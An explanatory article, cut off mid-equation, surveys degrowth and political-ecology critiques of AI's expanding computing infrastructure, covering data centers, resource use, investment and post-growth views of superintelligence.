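# Degrowth and ecological critiques of AI development and computing expansion

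## Degrowth, political ecology and the expansion of AI computing

Degrowth is a planned, democratic reduction of energy and material use in rich economies, combined with redistribution. It would replace the pursuit of growth in gross domestic product (GDP). The idea comes from environmental thought and predates the current boom in artificial intelligence (AI). Some of its supporters now apply it to AI because AI companies are building many data centers, which use a lot of electricity. Many of these writers also draw on political ecology, the study of how power and property determine who benefits from the use of nature and who is harmed by it.

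Three groups disagree about whether the expansion of AI computing should continue. Ecological critics oppose it because it uses energy, water and minerals and, in their view, helps a few companies accumulate capital. Safety advocates want AI slowed or regulated mainly because they fear that people will lose control of very capable systems. Supporters of expansion expect AI to speed up science, medicine and economic growth, and think losing those gains would be the greater harm.

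### What degrowth means

Degrowth scholars have never settled on one definition. Kallis (2018) describes degrowth as a political and social change that lets people live better on a smaller throughput, the flow of energy and materials through an economy from extraction to waste. Parrique (2025), in *Defining degrowth*, compared 115 definitions from 2006 to 2024 and identified five elements: people produce and consume less in total, do so to shrink their ecological footprints, plan the change democratically, share it fairly, and keep everyone's wellbeing secure. France, for example, has a footprint of 4.5 global hectares per person (hectares of world-average productivity), while its own ecosystems can supply 2.4.

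Degrowth would shrink polluting and inessential activities most, while others could expand, and would then hold the economy steady at a lower level of throughput. A recession also lowers output, but it is unplanned and serves no social or ecological purpose. Parrique compares degrowth to a diet and a recession to an amputation, which both cause weight loss.

The scholars differ slightly on GDP. Parrique says it would fall. Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025), in *Post-growth*, treat a lower GDP as a probable result of using fewer resources, not as a goal. Activists writing on the movement website degrowth.info object to any definition limited to throughput, because they also see degrowth as a network of people with shared values and practices. The throughput definition is easier to test, because researchers can measure energy and tonnes of material.

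### Why post-growth scholars reject GDP as a goal

Degrowth is one of several post-growth views, all of which reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*: economic activity remains tightly coupled to energy and material use, extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have what they need, and growth rates in wealthy countries have been falling for decades.

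The evidence on income and wellbeing is mixed. Kallis and colleagues report that countries typically reach the first seven of the United Nations' development goals, which include ending poverty and hunger and providing health care, schooling and safe water, at a GDP of about $15,000 per person in 2011 prices. They also cite the Easterlin paradox, in which richer people and richer countries report more happiness at any given time, yet happiness does not rise significantly with income over the years. Other economists dispute the paradox, and the result varies with the countries, period and measure of wellbeing used. Recessions do make people unhappier. The evidence therefore supports diminishing returns to income better than it supports a fixed level beyond which income stops improving wellbeing.

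Kallis and colleagues show that growth in GDP per person has slowed since 1960 in countries including the United States, Japan and Italy. Different economists blame ageing populations, debt, the shift from manufacturing to services and declining productivity in research. AI could disrupt this trend. O'Neill and colleagues collect forecasts of its effect, which range from marginal to explosive growth. The forecasts differ largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task that a human can, while most economists do not.

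### Relative and absolute decoupling

The claim that economic growth is coupled to resource use and emissions needs qualification, since economies do become more efficient. Decoupling means that GDP rises while resource use or emissions rise more slowly (relative decoupling) or fall (absolute decoupling).

In relative decoupling, resource use grows more slowly than GDP but still grows. If GDP grows by 3% a year while resource use per unit of GDP falls by 2%, total use rises by about 1% a year (1.03 × 0.98 = 1.0094). After 25 years, each unit of GDP takes 40% less than at the start, but the economy has roughly doubled and total use is 26% higher. For total use to fall while GDP grows by 3% a year, use per unit would have to drop by more than 2.9% every year. Researchers also apply a stricter test, sufficient decoupling, which requires total use to fall far enough to stay within ecological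 limits. Supporters of green growth believe that economies can pass this test while GDP keeps rising.

The record on materials favors the critics. Reviews summarized by Kallis and colleagues find that relative decoupling is common, but they find no sustained absolute decoupling once researchers count the materials used to make imported goods. This is partly because of the rebound effect, in which an efficiency gain leads to extra use. Carbon is different because clean energy can replace fossil fuels. Several high-income countries cut emissions while their economies grew between 2005 and 2015, even counting imports, though many were growing slowly. The cuts were also far too small by Kallis and colleagues' estimate of fair shares, which would require Britain to cut emissions by 10% a year and Sweden by 12%.

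The latest global figure is ambiguous too. In November the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projected that emissions would fall 0.4% that year, which it attributed to solar and wind power and to the energy shock from the Iran conflict. It added that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline. Two weeks later, in *A response to Corinne Le Quéré*, Parrique dismissed green growth as "a zombie theory" after a new study revived the argument.

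Pueyo (2019), in *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation*, offers a theoretical reason to expect trouble with energy in particular. In many industries unit costs fall as a power of cumulative production, a pattern known as Wright's law. Pueyo assumes that the energy needed per unit would behave in the same way if prices reflected it. If production grows at a rate *r*, learning by doing then lowers the energy per unit at a rate λ*r*, where λ is less than 1, and innovation from outside the industry lowers it by a further *h*. Total energy use changes at about

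(1 − λ)*r* − *h*

a year, and falls only if *h* is larger than (1 − λ)*r*. With growth of 3% and outside innovation of 1%, a rate that the economist William Nordhaus estimated for money costs, λ would have to exceed two thirds. Even then the decline would end as industries approached the physical minimum of energy for each task. The argument rests on a borrowed cost curve and on a fixed mix of goods, and it does not carry over to substances that industry can replace outright. Manufacturers gave up ozone-destroying refrigerants without major disruption, whereas every activity takes some energy.

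### Planetary boundaries and the Doughnut

Post-growth scholars usually use planetary boundaries to say how much reduction would be enough. These are limits that Earth scientists have estimated for nine processes that keep the planet stable. According to the *Planetary Health Check* (PIK, 2026), an annual assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, human activity has breached seven of the nine. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists climate change, the loss of living nature, nutrient pollution and synthetic substances as high-risk, and land use, fresh water and ocean acidification as breached but at lower risk. Airborne particles and the ozone layer remain within their limits. *Planetary Health Check 2026* (Globaïa, 2026), the official companion to the assessment, credits the ozone layer's recovery to the international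 ban on the chemicals that were destroying it.

The economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, first drawn in 2012, combines these limits with human needs. Its outer ring is an ecological ceiling made up of the nine planetary boundaries, and its inner ring is a social foundation of twelve needs such as food, health, housing and political voice. The aim is to get everyone into the space between them. *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance* (Fanning and Raworth, 2025) tracks both rings from 2000 to 2022, when world GDP more than doubled. The share of people falling short on the median social indicator fell from 47% to 35%, while median overshoot of the ecological limits grew from 75% to 96%. The richest fifth of countries, with 15% of the world's people, caused more than 40% of the overshoot, while the poorest two fifths suffered more than 60% of the shortfall.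 Degrowth scholars direct their demand for reduction at rich countries because of this imbalance.

### The physical chain of AI

Making and running an AI model requires a long physical supply chain. It starts at mines, which supply copper, rarer metals and the quartz that refiners turn into silicon. Chip factories then make the silicon into processors, using very pure water. *Limits to AI Growth* (Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker, 2025) cites a plant that can use 37 million litres a day. Operators install thousands of these processors in data centers, which need electricity for both computing and cooling. Many of the power plants that supply it also consume water.

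Developers use this equipment for training and inference. Training makes a model from data by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 16,000 processors with a peak power demand of about 27 megawatts, including cooling. Inference is running the finished model for users. Each answer takes very little energy. BLOOMz-7B, a small model, would have to produce about 590 million answers to use as much energy as its training did. A service with 100 million users would pass that number once each user had made six requests, so inference uses more energy than training for popular models.

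The chain ends in waste heat, chemical waste and discarded electronics. An estimate that covers only one link can miss much of the environmental impact. For example, researchers found that the electricity processors used to train the language model BLOOM accounted for only half of the total emissions from training. Most of the rest came from the data center's background electricity consumption and the manufacture of the processors.

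Political ecologists look at where the stages of AI's supply chain are located. O'Neill and colleagues describe the chain as a case of ecologically unequal exchange, trade in which poorer regions supply more resources and bear more damage than they are paid for. They argue that a few companies in rich countries keep most of the value.

### Why developers have increased compute

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Developers have kept adding more of it because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as parameters, training data and compute increase. The relation is a power law, so each further improvement takes much more compute than the last. If ten times the compute cuts a model's errors by a tenth, the next cut of a tenth requires ten times as much again.

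Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models doubled about every 18 months before 2010. O'Neill and colleagues put the doubling time for frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time, at five to six months between 2010 and 2024. Even at six months per doubling, compute would double 28 times in 14 years, an increase of about 270 million times. Electricity use grew far less because chips also became more efficient.

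In early 2025, Bhardwaj and colleagues expected a barrier to further progress in AI, citing an estimate that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the success rate of AI-written programs only from about 65% to about 75%. But progress continued, and in 2026 O'Neill and colleagues found that the difficulty of tasks models can complete was doubling about every seven months. Companies are also under pressure to keep buying chips because they expect competitors to overtake them if they stop.

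### From *The Limits to Growth* to the data center disputes

The argument over limits took its modern form in 1972 with *The Limits to Growth*. The report fitted World3, a computer model of the world economy, to data from 1900 to 1970 and ran it forward to 2100. In the standard run, industry used up an ever larger share of resources until output collapsed, followed by food supply and population. Economists such as Robert Solow answered that scarcity would raise prices, which would lead firms to save resources or find substitutes. Falling commodity prices in the 1980s seemed to prove them right. Prices have since risen, and Kallis and colleagues find that the world has most closely followed a different run, one with twice the initial resources, in which pollution causes the collapse. They caution that a good fit up to 2020 does not show that a collapse will come.

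In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich raised a different objection, about what large technical systems do to the people who depend on them. Convivial tools, in his terms, increase people's autonomy and stay under their control, while industrial tools make people dependent and crowd out the alternatives, as when a city built for cars becomes hard to cross on foot. O'Neill and colleagues apply this distinction to AI, accepting specialized systems that people use to solve particular problems and rejecting systems that make decisions on people's behalf.

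The French word *décroissance* (degrowth) appeared in the early 2000s, according to Parrique (2025) in *A response to The Financial Times*. Activists adopted it first, then academics. Weiss and Cattaneo (2017), in *Degrowth*, reviewed 91 articles from 2006 to 2015 and found mostly conceptual essays until 2012, then more modelling and empirical work. The quality of this literature is still disputed. One critical review classed almost 90% of degrowth studies as opinion. Parrique replied that the review omitted much of the empirical research and that its standard would disqualify most of political economy.

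Computer scientists came to the subject separately. The Computing within Limits research community studies forms of computing that support wellbeing within ecological and material limits. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) connected degrowth with the prospect of machines that outperform humans at nearly everything, but few degrowth scholars took up the theme. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big, and pointed out that the communities least likely to benefit from them would suffer much of the environmental harm.

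By then, people who lived near the chain could see it. When Google planned a data center in Uruguay, critics calculated during a drought that the water it would use could supply 55,000 people. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded growing organized resistance by January 2025. During 2025 and 2026, the disputes widened from single sites to general policy, and opponents began to press for a data center moratorium. This is a legal halt to approving or building data centers, for a fixed time or until developers meet certain conditions.

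## The degrowth case against AI expansion

Degrowth writers argue against building more data centers anywhere, whereas people who fight a particular one usually have local reasons, such as water, noise or electricity bills. Some degrowth writers argue that AI is approaching limits that companies can postpone but not remove. Others consider AI's own resource use a minor problem and object that its expansion makes a small elite richer and more powerful. A third argument is that AI raises consumption in the rest of the economy, for example by making advertising more effective. These arguments don't depend on one another, and they point to different remedies.

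### Feedback loops and limits

Bhardwaj and colleagues give the fullest version of the limits argument. They use system dynamics, the method behind *The Limits to Growth*, which treats a system as a set of feedback loops. Growth causes more growth in a reinforcing loop and triggers something that slows it in a balancing loop. The simplest pattern, also called "limits to growth", has one of each. The reinforcing loop makes the system grow until it nears its carrying capacity, the most its surroundings can support. The balancing loop then slows growth until the system levels off. Sales of a new product follow this pattern, slowing once almost everyone who wants it has bought it.

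In Bhardwaj and colleagues' diagram of AI, six reinforcing loops drive growth. Better models attract investment, which pays for larger models, and each company's spending puts pressure on its competitors to spend more. Publicity brings in more money. Larger models also create demand for better chips, which make still larger models possible. The only balancing loop is the diminishing returns that scaling laws predict. Environmental damage and social harm appear as results of growth, but no arrow leads from them back to investment. This is because the researchers find that nobody effectively holds AI companies to account, which, if true, means the companies could do a great deal of damage without slowing down.

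In January 2025 Bhardwaj and colleagues identified six barriers to further growth: diminishing returns in performance, a shortage of training data, weak returns on investment, a shortage of energy, accountability for environmental damage, and organized resistance. They judged that only performance, data and energy were limiting the industry. Capital was still plentiful, and neither regulators nor the public had much power over the companies.

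### Why the industry's fixes might fail

AI companies are trying to overcome barriers in performance, data and energy. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect each fix to help temporarily but make the underlying problem worse.

To improve performance, companies build more data centers and design more efficient chips. One forecast that the paper quotes has a training run in 2030 using 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B did. Three changes would together make the run 24 times as power-efficient, so it would need about 200 times as much power, or more than 5 gigawatts. One of these changes is to train for three times as long, which lowers the power demand but saves no energy. The other two would make the run only eight times as energy-efficient, so it would use about 600 times as much energy in total. Bhardwaj and colleagues also expect cheaper computing to cause a rebound effect.

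Developers address the scarcity of data by training models on synthetic data, which other AI models generate. This risks model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the output of the last, errors build up, and the models reflect the original human data less accurately. AI-written text also spreads across the web, where developers collect their training data. Wordfreq, a project that tracked how often people use different words, shut down in 2024 because generative AI had polluted its sources. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this pattern "fixes that fail".

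When electricity runs short, companies sign contracts for more gas, nuclear and renewable power, such as Microsoft's $10 billion deal for 10.5 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2030. In system dynamics, this is "shifting the burden", in which a quick remedy draws effort away from a lasting one. For Bhardwaj and colleagues, the lasting remedy is frugal AI, which would aim for models that do a job well enough with few resources.

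The predicted result is overshoot and collapse. The diagram for this pattern adds one arrow to the first diagram to show that the system's own activity reduces its carrying capacity. A herd that eats grass faster than it regrows will exceed the limit of its pasture and then shrink, because less pasture remains. Bhardwaj and colleagues think AI could similarly deplete the web as a source of data and the ecosystems that supply its water and absorb its pollution.

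All of this is a qualitative causal diagram, not a model fitted to data as World3 was. An arrow shows that one thing increases or reduces another, but not by how much or how soon, so nobody can use the diagram to calculate when a barrier will stop growth or whether a fix's benefits will outweigh its side effects. An industry that leveled off safely would fit most of the same arrows. Overshoot follows only if the damage outpaces the industry's ability to adapt, which the paper assumes but does not measure. The diagram is more useful as a list of mechanisms to check against events.

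Li (2026), writing in the socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, bases a different argument for limits on physics. By the second law of thermodynamics, every computation turns usable energy into waste heat, and no design can avoid this. Li concludes that efficiency cannot make a constantly growing AI industry sustainable. But the second law applies equally to hospitals and bakeries, and it sets no particular ceiling on computing, because the Earth keeps receiving usable energy from the sun and radiating heat into space. The lasting damage that Li describes, such as carbon in the atmosphere and emptied aquifers, depends on how operators power and cool their machines. Li accepts that physics cannot explain why companies compute on this scale, and attributes the scale to competition between them.

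### The six barriers by late 2026

The technical barriers have turned out to be the weakest. Bhardwaj and colleagues quoted an estimate that a trillion-dollar model would write working programs just over 91% of the time, compared with about 75% for a model that cost $100 million. The gain looks small for 10,000 times the money, but it would cut failures from about 25% to 9%. The estimate also considered only scale, and developers have improved their methods too. O'Neill and colleagues' findings on task difficulty show that diminishing returns have not stopped progress. A shortage of data has not stopped it either. Researchers have demonstrated model collapse in experiments, but commercial models have kept improving as AI-written text has filled the web.

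Limited energy supply has so far delayed data center construction but not stopped it. Cathy Kunkel writes in *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (New Labor Forum) that buyers of large gas turbines now wait five to seven years, about twice as long as a couple of years earlier. The companies have responded by adding supply, much as Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted. In Louisiana, for example, the utility Entergy is building three gas-fired power plants for a single Meta data center.

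Studies of returns on AI investment have produced conflicting results. Kunkel cites a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which only 5% of corporate AI pilot projects produced savings. *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows* (Goldman, 2026) reports a survey of 10,000 businesses in which 60% said they had a measurable return. The first study counted savings from trial projects, while the second relied on businesses' own reports. Neither shows whether the companies that build data centers will recover their money. Bhardwaj and colleagues cited an estimate that those companies needed about $600 billion a year in revenue to break even and were about $500 billion short. By the autumn of 2026, investors were worried about the same gap.

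Accountability for environmental damage has hardly been a barrier to AI expansion. When Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote, the law did not require data centers to report their water use, and companies were lobbying to keep it secret. Many companies relied on carbon credits, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, but a study of more than 2,000 projects found that only 16% of credits corresponded to real reductions. Kunkel finds that technology companies have since retreated from their climate pledges.

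Resistance has grown, with mixed results. Residents have defeated projects in Virginia and Indiana, and the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned data center construction for a year. But in Saline Township, Michigan, the developer sued after the board voted down a large data center for OpenAI and Oracle. Goldman reports that the township settled within weeks and that construction began less than two months after the vote. Developers defeated in one town may also move to another, so the number of defeated projects is a poor measure of total capacity.

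So far, the record supports Bhardwaj and colleagues' account that growth is strong and the restraints on it are weak, but not their prediction that the fixes will fail.

### Kwet on wealth and unequal exchange

Some degrowth writers think this debate is about the wrong problem. Michael Kwet, in *Digital Degrowth and ‘Smart’ Cities*, calls the concern about AI's emissions, electricity and water use "wildly overstated" at the global level, though he accepts that the local problems can be serious. He points out that information and communications technology used about 4% of the world's energy in 2020, and that data centers used 24% of that, or roughly 1% of the total. These figures predate most of the AI boom, so they are weak evidence about energy use in 2026.

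In an excerpt from his book *Digital Degrowth* (2024) on the news site Truthdig, Kwet says that the digital economy does most of its environmental harm through elite accumulation and ecologically unequal exchange. The world uses about 100 billion tonnes of materials a year, and he thinks it must cut this by as much as half and then cap it. Under a cap, poor people can consume more only if rich people consume less. In his view, digital companies make that harder by concentrating wealth in rich countries, mainly the United States, and by helping resource-intensive industries such as fast fashion and industrial farming to grow.

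Kwet calls the resulting international order digital colonialism. Companies in rich countries own the software, cloud services and data, while workers in poorer countries mine metals, label training data and remove disturbing material from social media. He calculated that American companies make up 55% of the world's 1,000 largest technology companies and hold 77% of their market value. China has 6% of both. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* puts private AI investment in 2025 at about $345 billion worldwide. The United States received $286 billion of this, more than 23 times as much as China. These figures leave out state funding, so they probably exaggerate the difference.

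These numbers are good evidence of concentrated ownership, but they do not measure the environmental damage it causes. A company's market value depends on the profits investors expect, and two companies of equal value can use very different amounts of material. To demonstrate unequal exchange, a researcher would have to trace the materials and labor in digital products across borders and compare them with what each region earned. In *Digital Degrowth*, a largely favorable review of the book, Daire Ní Chnáimh also complains that Kwet never properly explains how digital colonialism differs from other kinds of colonialism.

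Kwet estimates that perfect equality would give a family of four about $80,000 a year, but dividing his $100 trillion figure for the world economy among 8 billion people yields $50,000 for four. The higher figure matches another estimate he uses, $20,000 per person, which appears to adjust for lower prices in poor countries. Either figure supports his main point that equality would require large cuts in the living standards of most people in rich countries if total production has to fall.

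### McQuillan and decomputing

In *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing* (2025), Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, treats scale as AI's driving principle and connects it to the ideology of growth. He argues that AI needs ever more data, computing and energy, and that governments accept these demands because they hope AI will revive economic growth. *Labour's AI Action Plan* (McQuillan, 2025) applies this criticism to the British government, which in his view has fixed on AI-led growth instead of real change. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (McQuillan, 2026) goes further and describes data center construction as a way for those in power to keep control as the existing political order weakens.

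McQuillan's alternative is decomputing, which means reducing society's dependence on large-scale computing. An earlier essay, No Tech Magazine's *To Decarbonize We Must Decomputerize* (2019), similarly proposed keeping some parts of life free of data collection and computing, but stressed that this "doesn't mean no computers". McQuillan combines decomputing with degrowth and Illich's idea of convivial tools.

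In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan explains how people could put decomputing into practice. Union branches, parent-teacher associations and activist groups would form people's councils on AI, through which workers and residents could refuse AI systems together. Communities would oppose very large data centers through their own assemblies instead of appealing to regulators, whom McQuillan considers too close to the industry. The councils would also judge other technologies, using questions the researcher Andrea Vetter drew from Illich's work, such as how a tool affects relations between people and how it interacts with living things. McQuillan cites the occupied GKN factory in Italy, where workers have switched from truck axles to cargo bikes and solar panels, as an example of what might follow.

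McQuillan is right that AI companies pursue scale and that governments promote AI for the sake of growth. It is harder to show that growth ideology causes the scaling. Scaling laws give developers a technical reason to build larger models, and competition gives them a commercial one. A country that had given up GDP growth might still want powerful AI for its army. McQuillan also argues that AI fails to do what its makers promise. That argument has weakened as models have improved, but decomputing does not depend on it. People might reasonably refuse a system that works well if they object to what it is for, who controls it or what it does to their jobs.

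Councils are also largely untested as a way of limiting computing. A workplace council could keep an AI system out of an office, but the data center that runs it would probably serve other customers instead. To reduce total computing, refusals would have to be widespread enough to lower demand, or communities would have to block the construction of data centers.

### Lohmann on cheap labor and energy

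Larry Lohmann, of the British research and solidarity group The Corner House, sees little new in AI. In *Larry Lohmann*, an interview published by bianet, he compares its chips and cooling systems to nineteenth-century power looms. When profits fall, companies look for machines that cut labor costs and for places where labor, energy and raw materials are cheap. AI offers both. It threatens to replace some workers and puts pressure on others, and it relies on poorly paid people in countries such as Kenya, India and Madagascar to prepare data and check results. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a wage of $1.46 an hour for this kind of work.

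Lohmann makes a less familiar argument about energy. Before industrialization, people used particular sources of energy for particular purposes, such as a river for a mill or wood for cooking. Industry turned these into what he calls "abstract energy", a uniform supply that can run any machine anywhere. This gave companies a reason to take over land and rivers, whatever local people used them for. In his view wind and solar farms continue this pattern, because a solar farm that powers a data center also takes land from other uses. He would therefore oppose even a data center that ran entirely on new renewable power, which most environmental critics would regard as a great improvement.

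Lohmann also doubts that AI can restore profits. Karl Marx called machinery "dead labour" because it is the product of past work, and he argued that profit ultimately comes from the living workers who use it. On this view, if AI replaced those workers, it would destroy the source of the profit it was meant to increase. Few economists outside the Marxist tradition accept this theory of value, but Lohmann's observations about low wages and the seizure of land and water do not depend on it.

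At least one of his numbers is wrong. He says that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, Chile, would have used more than 1,000 times as much drinking water as the area's 88,000 residents. That much water would supply 88 million people, more than four times the population of Chile. Volunteers did defeat the project, and losing much less water could still have been serious during a long drought.

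### AI spending and the fall in AI shares

Capital spending in 2026 offers a partial test of the claim about accumulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, calculates that five companies plan to spend as much as $828 billion that year on data centers, chips and other infrastructure. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion, while the upper estimates are $205 billion for Alphabet, $145 billion for Meta and $88 billion for SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts the total for the four companies other than SpaceX at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

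The companies no longer earn enough to pay for all this. In the third quarter, all of the five except Microsoft had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. The companies have increasingly borrowed money or sold shares to make up the difference.

Li's account of competition would explain why they continue. A company with more computing power can train better models and attract more users, so any company that holds back risks losing its market. This creates a collective action problem, in which each company has a reason to build even if all of them would be better off building less. The problem can arise even if no one in the industry believes in endless growth.

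Investors became nervous in the autumn. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on October 30, partly because of AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). By the end of November, an index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value in two months, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

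If competition forces companies to spend, they should keep building even when shareholders object. Early evidence suggests that they do. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) found that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year before. At the end of October, Meta raised the lower end of its forecast by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Companies had little time to respond to the November falls, so their plans for 2027 will be a better test.

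Customer demand is another, simpler explanation for the spending. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, rose 48% in the third quarter to $33.2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). A company that expects demand to keep growing at that rate would build more data centers whether or not its competitors did. Competition and demand probably both contribute, but the spending totals don't show how much each contributes.

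The fall in share prices is some evidence against the claim that AI is enriching an elite, since much of the loss fell on wealthy shareholders. A Marxist critic could reply that crises are a normal part of accumulation. But if a boom and a crash both count as confirmation, stock prices cannot test the theory. Data center ownership after a crash would be better evidence. If the largest companies bought failed competitors' assets cheaply, ownership would become even more concentrated.

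The sell-off may also have created the link from public opposition back to investment that Bhardwaj and colleagues found missing. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors worried, among other things, that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. If so, local opposition would raise the cost of capital for the whole industry, even where it failed to stop a project.

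### AI and total consumption

AI could also increase resource use outside data centers by leading people to buy more. Ní Chnáimh argues that even if Amazon ran all its servers and delivery trucks on renewable energy, its website would still speed up the sale of cheap clothes that people soon throw away. The same reasoning applies to the AI tools that Microsoft sells to oil companies to help them extract as much oil as possible.

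The effect of targeted advertising on total spending is easy to exaggerate. Companies use AI to predict who will respond to an advertisement and to write different versions for different people. If this works, the advertiser sells more. But a household that spends more on shoes has to spend less on something else, unless it saves less, borrows more or works longer hours. Much of the advertiser's gain may therefore come from other sellers. Advertising can still increase throughput without raising total spending, for example by persuading people to buy furniture with money they would have spent on music lessons.

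A shopping agent is an AI system that finds products and buys them for its user. It removes some of the effort of shopping, and with it the delay in which people sometimes change their minds. A developer that controls the agent and earns a commission on each sale has a reason to make it encourage purchases. An agent that served only its user could instead ignore advertisements, look for secondhand goods and cancel forgotten subscriptions.

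Cheaper production is the most plausible of the three mechanisms, because it lets the same income buy more. If AI cuts the cost of designing and selling shirts, and their price falls from $20 to $18, someone who spends $180 a year on shirts can buy ten instead of nine. If they still buy nine, they have $18 left to spend on something else. The effect on throughput then depends on what they buy with it, since a flight uses far more energy than a haircut at the same price. But AI might also reduce waste in factories, which would lower throughput.

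The figures from 2026 do not show a surge in shopping. InternetUA reports that sales at Amazon's own online stores grew by only 2% in the third quarter, the lowest rate in more than three years, and that its advertising revenue grew by 11%, the slowest since Amazon began publishing the figure in 2022. Alphabet's advertising growth was its lowest in five quarters. Amazon had moved its annual Prime Day sale out of the quarter, which explains part of the slowdown, but its results were weaker than analysts expected even after allowing for the move. These numbers do not disprove the argument, because sales might have grown even more slowly without AI, and Amazon's revenue is a poor measure of total consumption.

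To test whether AI raises household consumption, researchers could give a shopping agent to a random half of a large group of households and compare the two halves' total spending over a year. They would then need to estimate the energy and materials that went into those purchases. Until someone does this, the claim that AI raises consumption rests mainly on inference.

The increase in companies' own purchases is much better documented. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* quotes an estimate by S&P Global economists that data centers and related technology accounted for 80% of the rise in American private demand in the first half of 2025. Private demand here means household consumption plus investment by businesses and households. It includes imported chips and servers, so the estimate overstates how much AI added to American production. But it supports the degrowth critics' claim that building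 AI infrastructure has itself become a major source of economic growth.

### Abolition, caps or common ownership

The critics disagree about what should happen to AI. McQuillan is closest to wanting it abolished, and Utrata's *Abolish AI!!* presents decomputing as abolition. McQuillan has also described decomputing more moderately. In HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024), he called for collective action to constrain computing that is "out of balance with social and environmental justice", which would allow some computing to continue.

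Kwet's ten-point Digital Tech Deal would end intellectual property, put networks, platforms and data under social ownership, and run the infrastructure at cost. It would also abolish the advertising industry and stop manufacturers from designing devices to wear out early. Kwet dismisses antitrust law, which breaks up or restrains monopolies, as far too mild, and says the evidence refutes the claim that it makes industries less concentrated. He wants a cap on the world's total use of materials. A limit on AI alone would miss most of the damage that concerns him.

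Li would put data centers under public control and keep the total amount of computing within ecological limits. Communities would decide what the centers are for, favoring uses such as public health and renewable energy management over advertising and financial trading. Bhardwaj and colleagues ask for less. They would begin by having AI researchers count low resource use, as well as good performance, as progress.

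Kwet and McQuillan disagree mainly about whether the harm comes from AI's owners or from the technology. Kwet thinks communities could use the same means of computation for better ends. McQuillan believes that technologies carry the politics of the people who built them, and that AI suits centralized control whoever owns it. For this reason, he rejects European plans for "sovereign AI", which would replace American systems with European ones. His objection probably applies less to a small model that a hospital runs on its own computers to read X-rays than to a frontier model, because only the frontier model needs the centralized infrastructure he describes.

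Neither common ownership nor a cap would achieve everything the critics want. A data center uses as much electricity under public ownership, and a democratic government might build more if voters liked the services. A cap would limit the damage but could enrich the companies that already own data centers by making their capacity scarcer and more valuable. A government could prevent this by auctioning the right to compute or by taxing the extra profit. Li's combination of the two is more coherent than either alone, though Li does not say how high the cap should be or who would enforce it across borders.

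They also disagree about tactics. In *AI is capital*, the political theorist Jodi Dean treats the struggle against data centers as a struggle against capital. Kwet regards the focus on data centers as a distraction from inequality and American power. He believes that degrowth requires a worldwide revolution and admits that it may not come in time. Ní Chnáimh, who shares his politics, sees no straightforward way to carry out his plan and doubts that a mass movement will begin with digital technology. She finds his case strongest on software, because open-source programs already exist and every school in the Indian state of Kerala uses them. Hardware is harder because Kwet wants to bring its international supply chain under social ownership but has not worked out how.

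## The post-growth account of superintelligence

McQuillan's criticism of AI rests partly on the claim that it fails to do what its makers promise. A smaller group of post-growth writers assumes it will succeed and asks what would happen if developers created superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in an economy organized around growth. Pueyo raised the question in 2018. O'Neill and colleagues took it up in 2026 and knew of only one other study that connected post-growth research with AI.

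Both works respond to the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Most alignment researchers treat this as a technical problem. Post-growth writers think the economy could cause a disaster even if engineers solve it, or could make it harder to solve.

### Pueyo's thought experiment

Pueyo assumes that engineers have solved the technical side of alignment and that governments follow neoliberal policies, which leave as many decisions as possible to markets. In this scenario, companies hand their management to superintelligent systems.

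Some economists hold that companies in competitive markets tend to maximize their growth. Managers may want growth for their own reasons, but Pueyo emphasizes a mechanism similar to natural selection. Companies that grow faster come to make up more of the economy, whatever anyone intended. Growth depends heavily on retained earnings, the income that a company keeps and reinvests, so selection should favor companies that retain more. For all companies together, retained earnings (RE) are

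RE = F(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

The symbols have the following meanings:

- F is the value of what companies produce, which also depends on the state of the environment.
- R is natural resources, L is labor, and K is capital, including intelligent machines.
- w is wages, so w·L is the total wage bill.
- i is the return on capital that companies pay to households, as dividends and interest.
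- δ is depreciation, the rate at which capital wears out or becomes obsolete.
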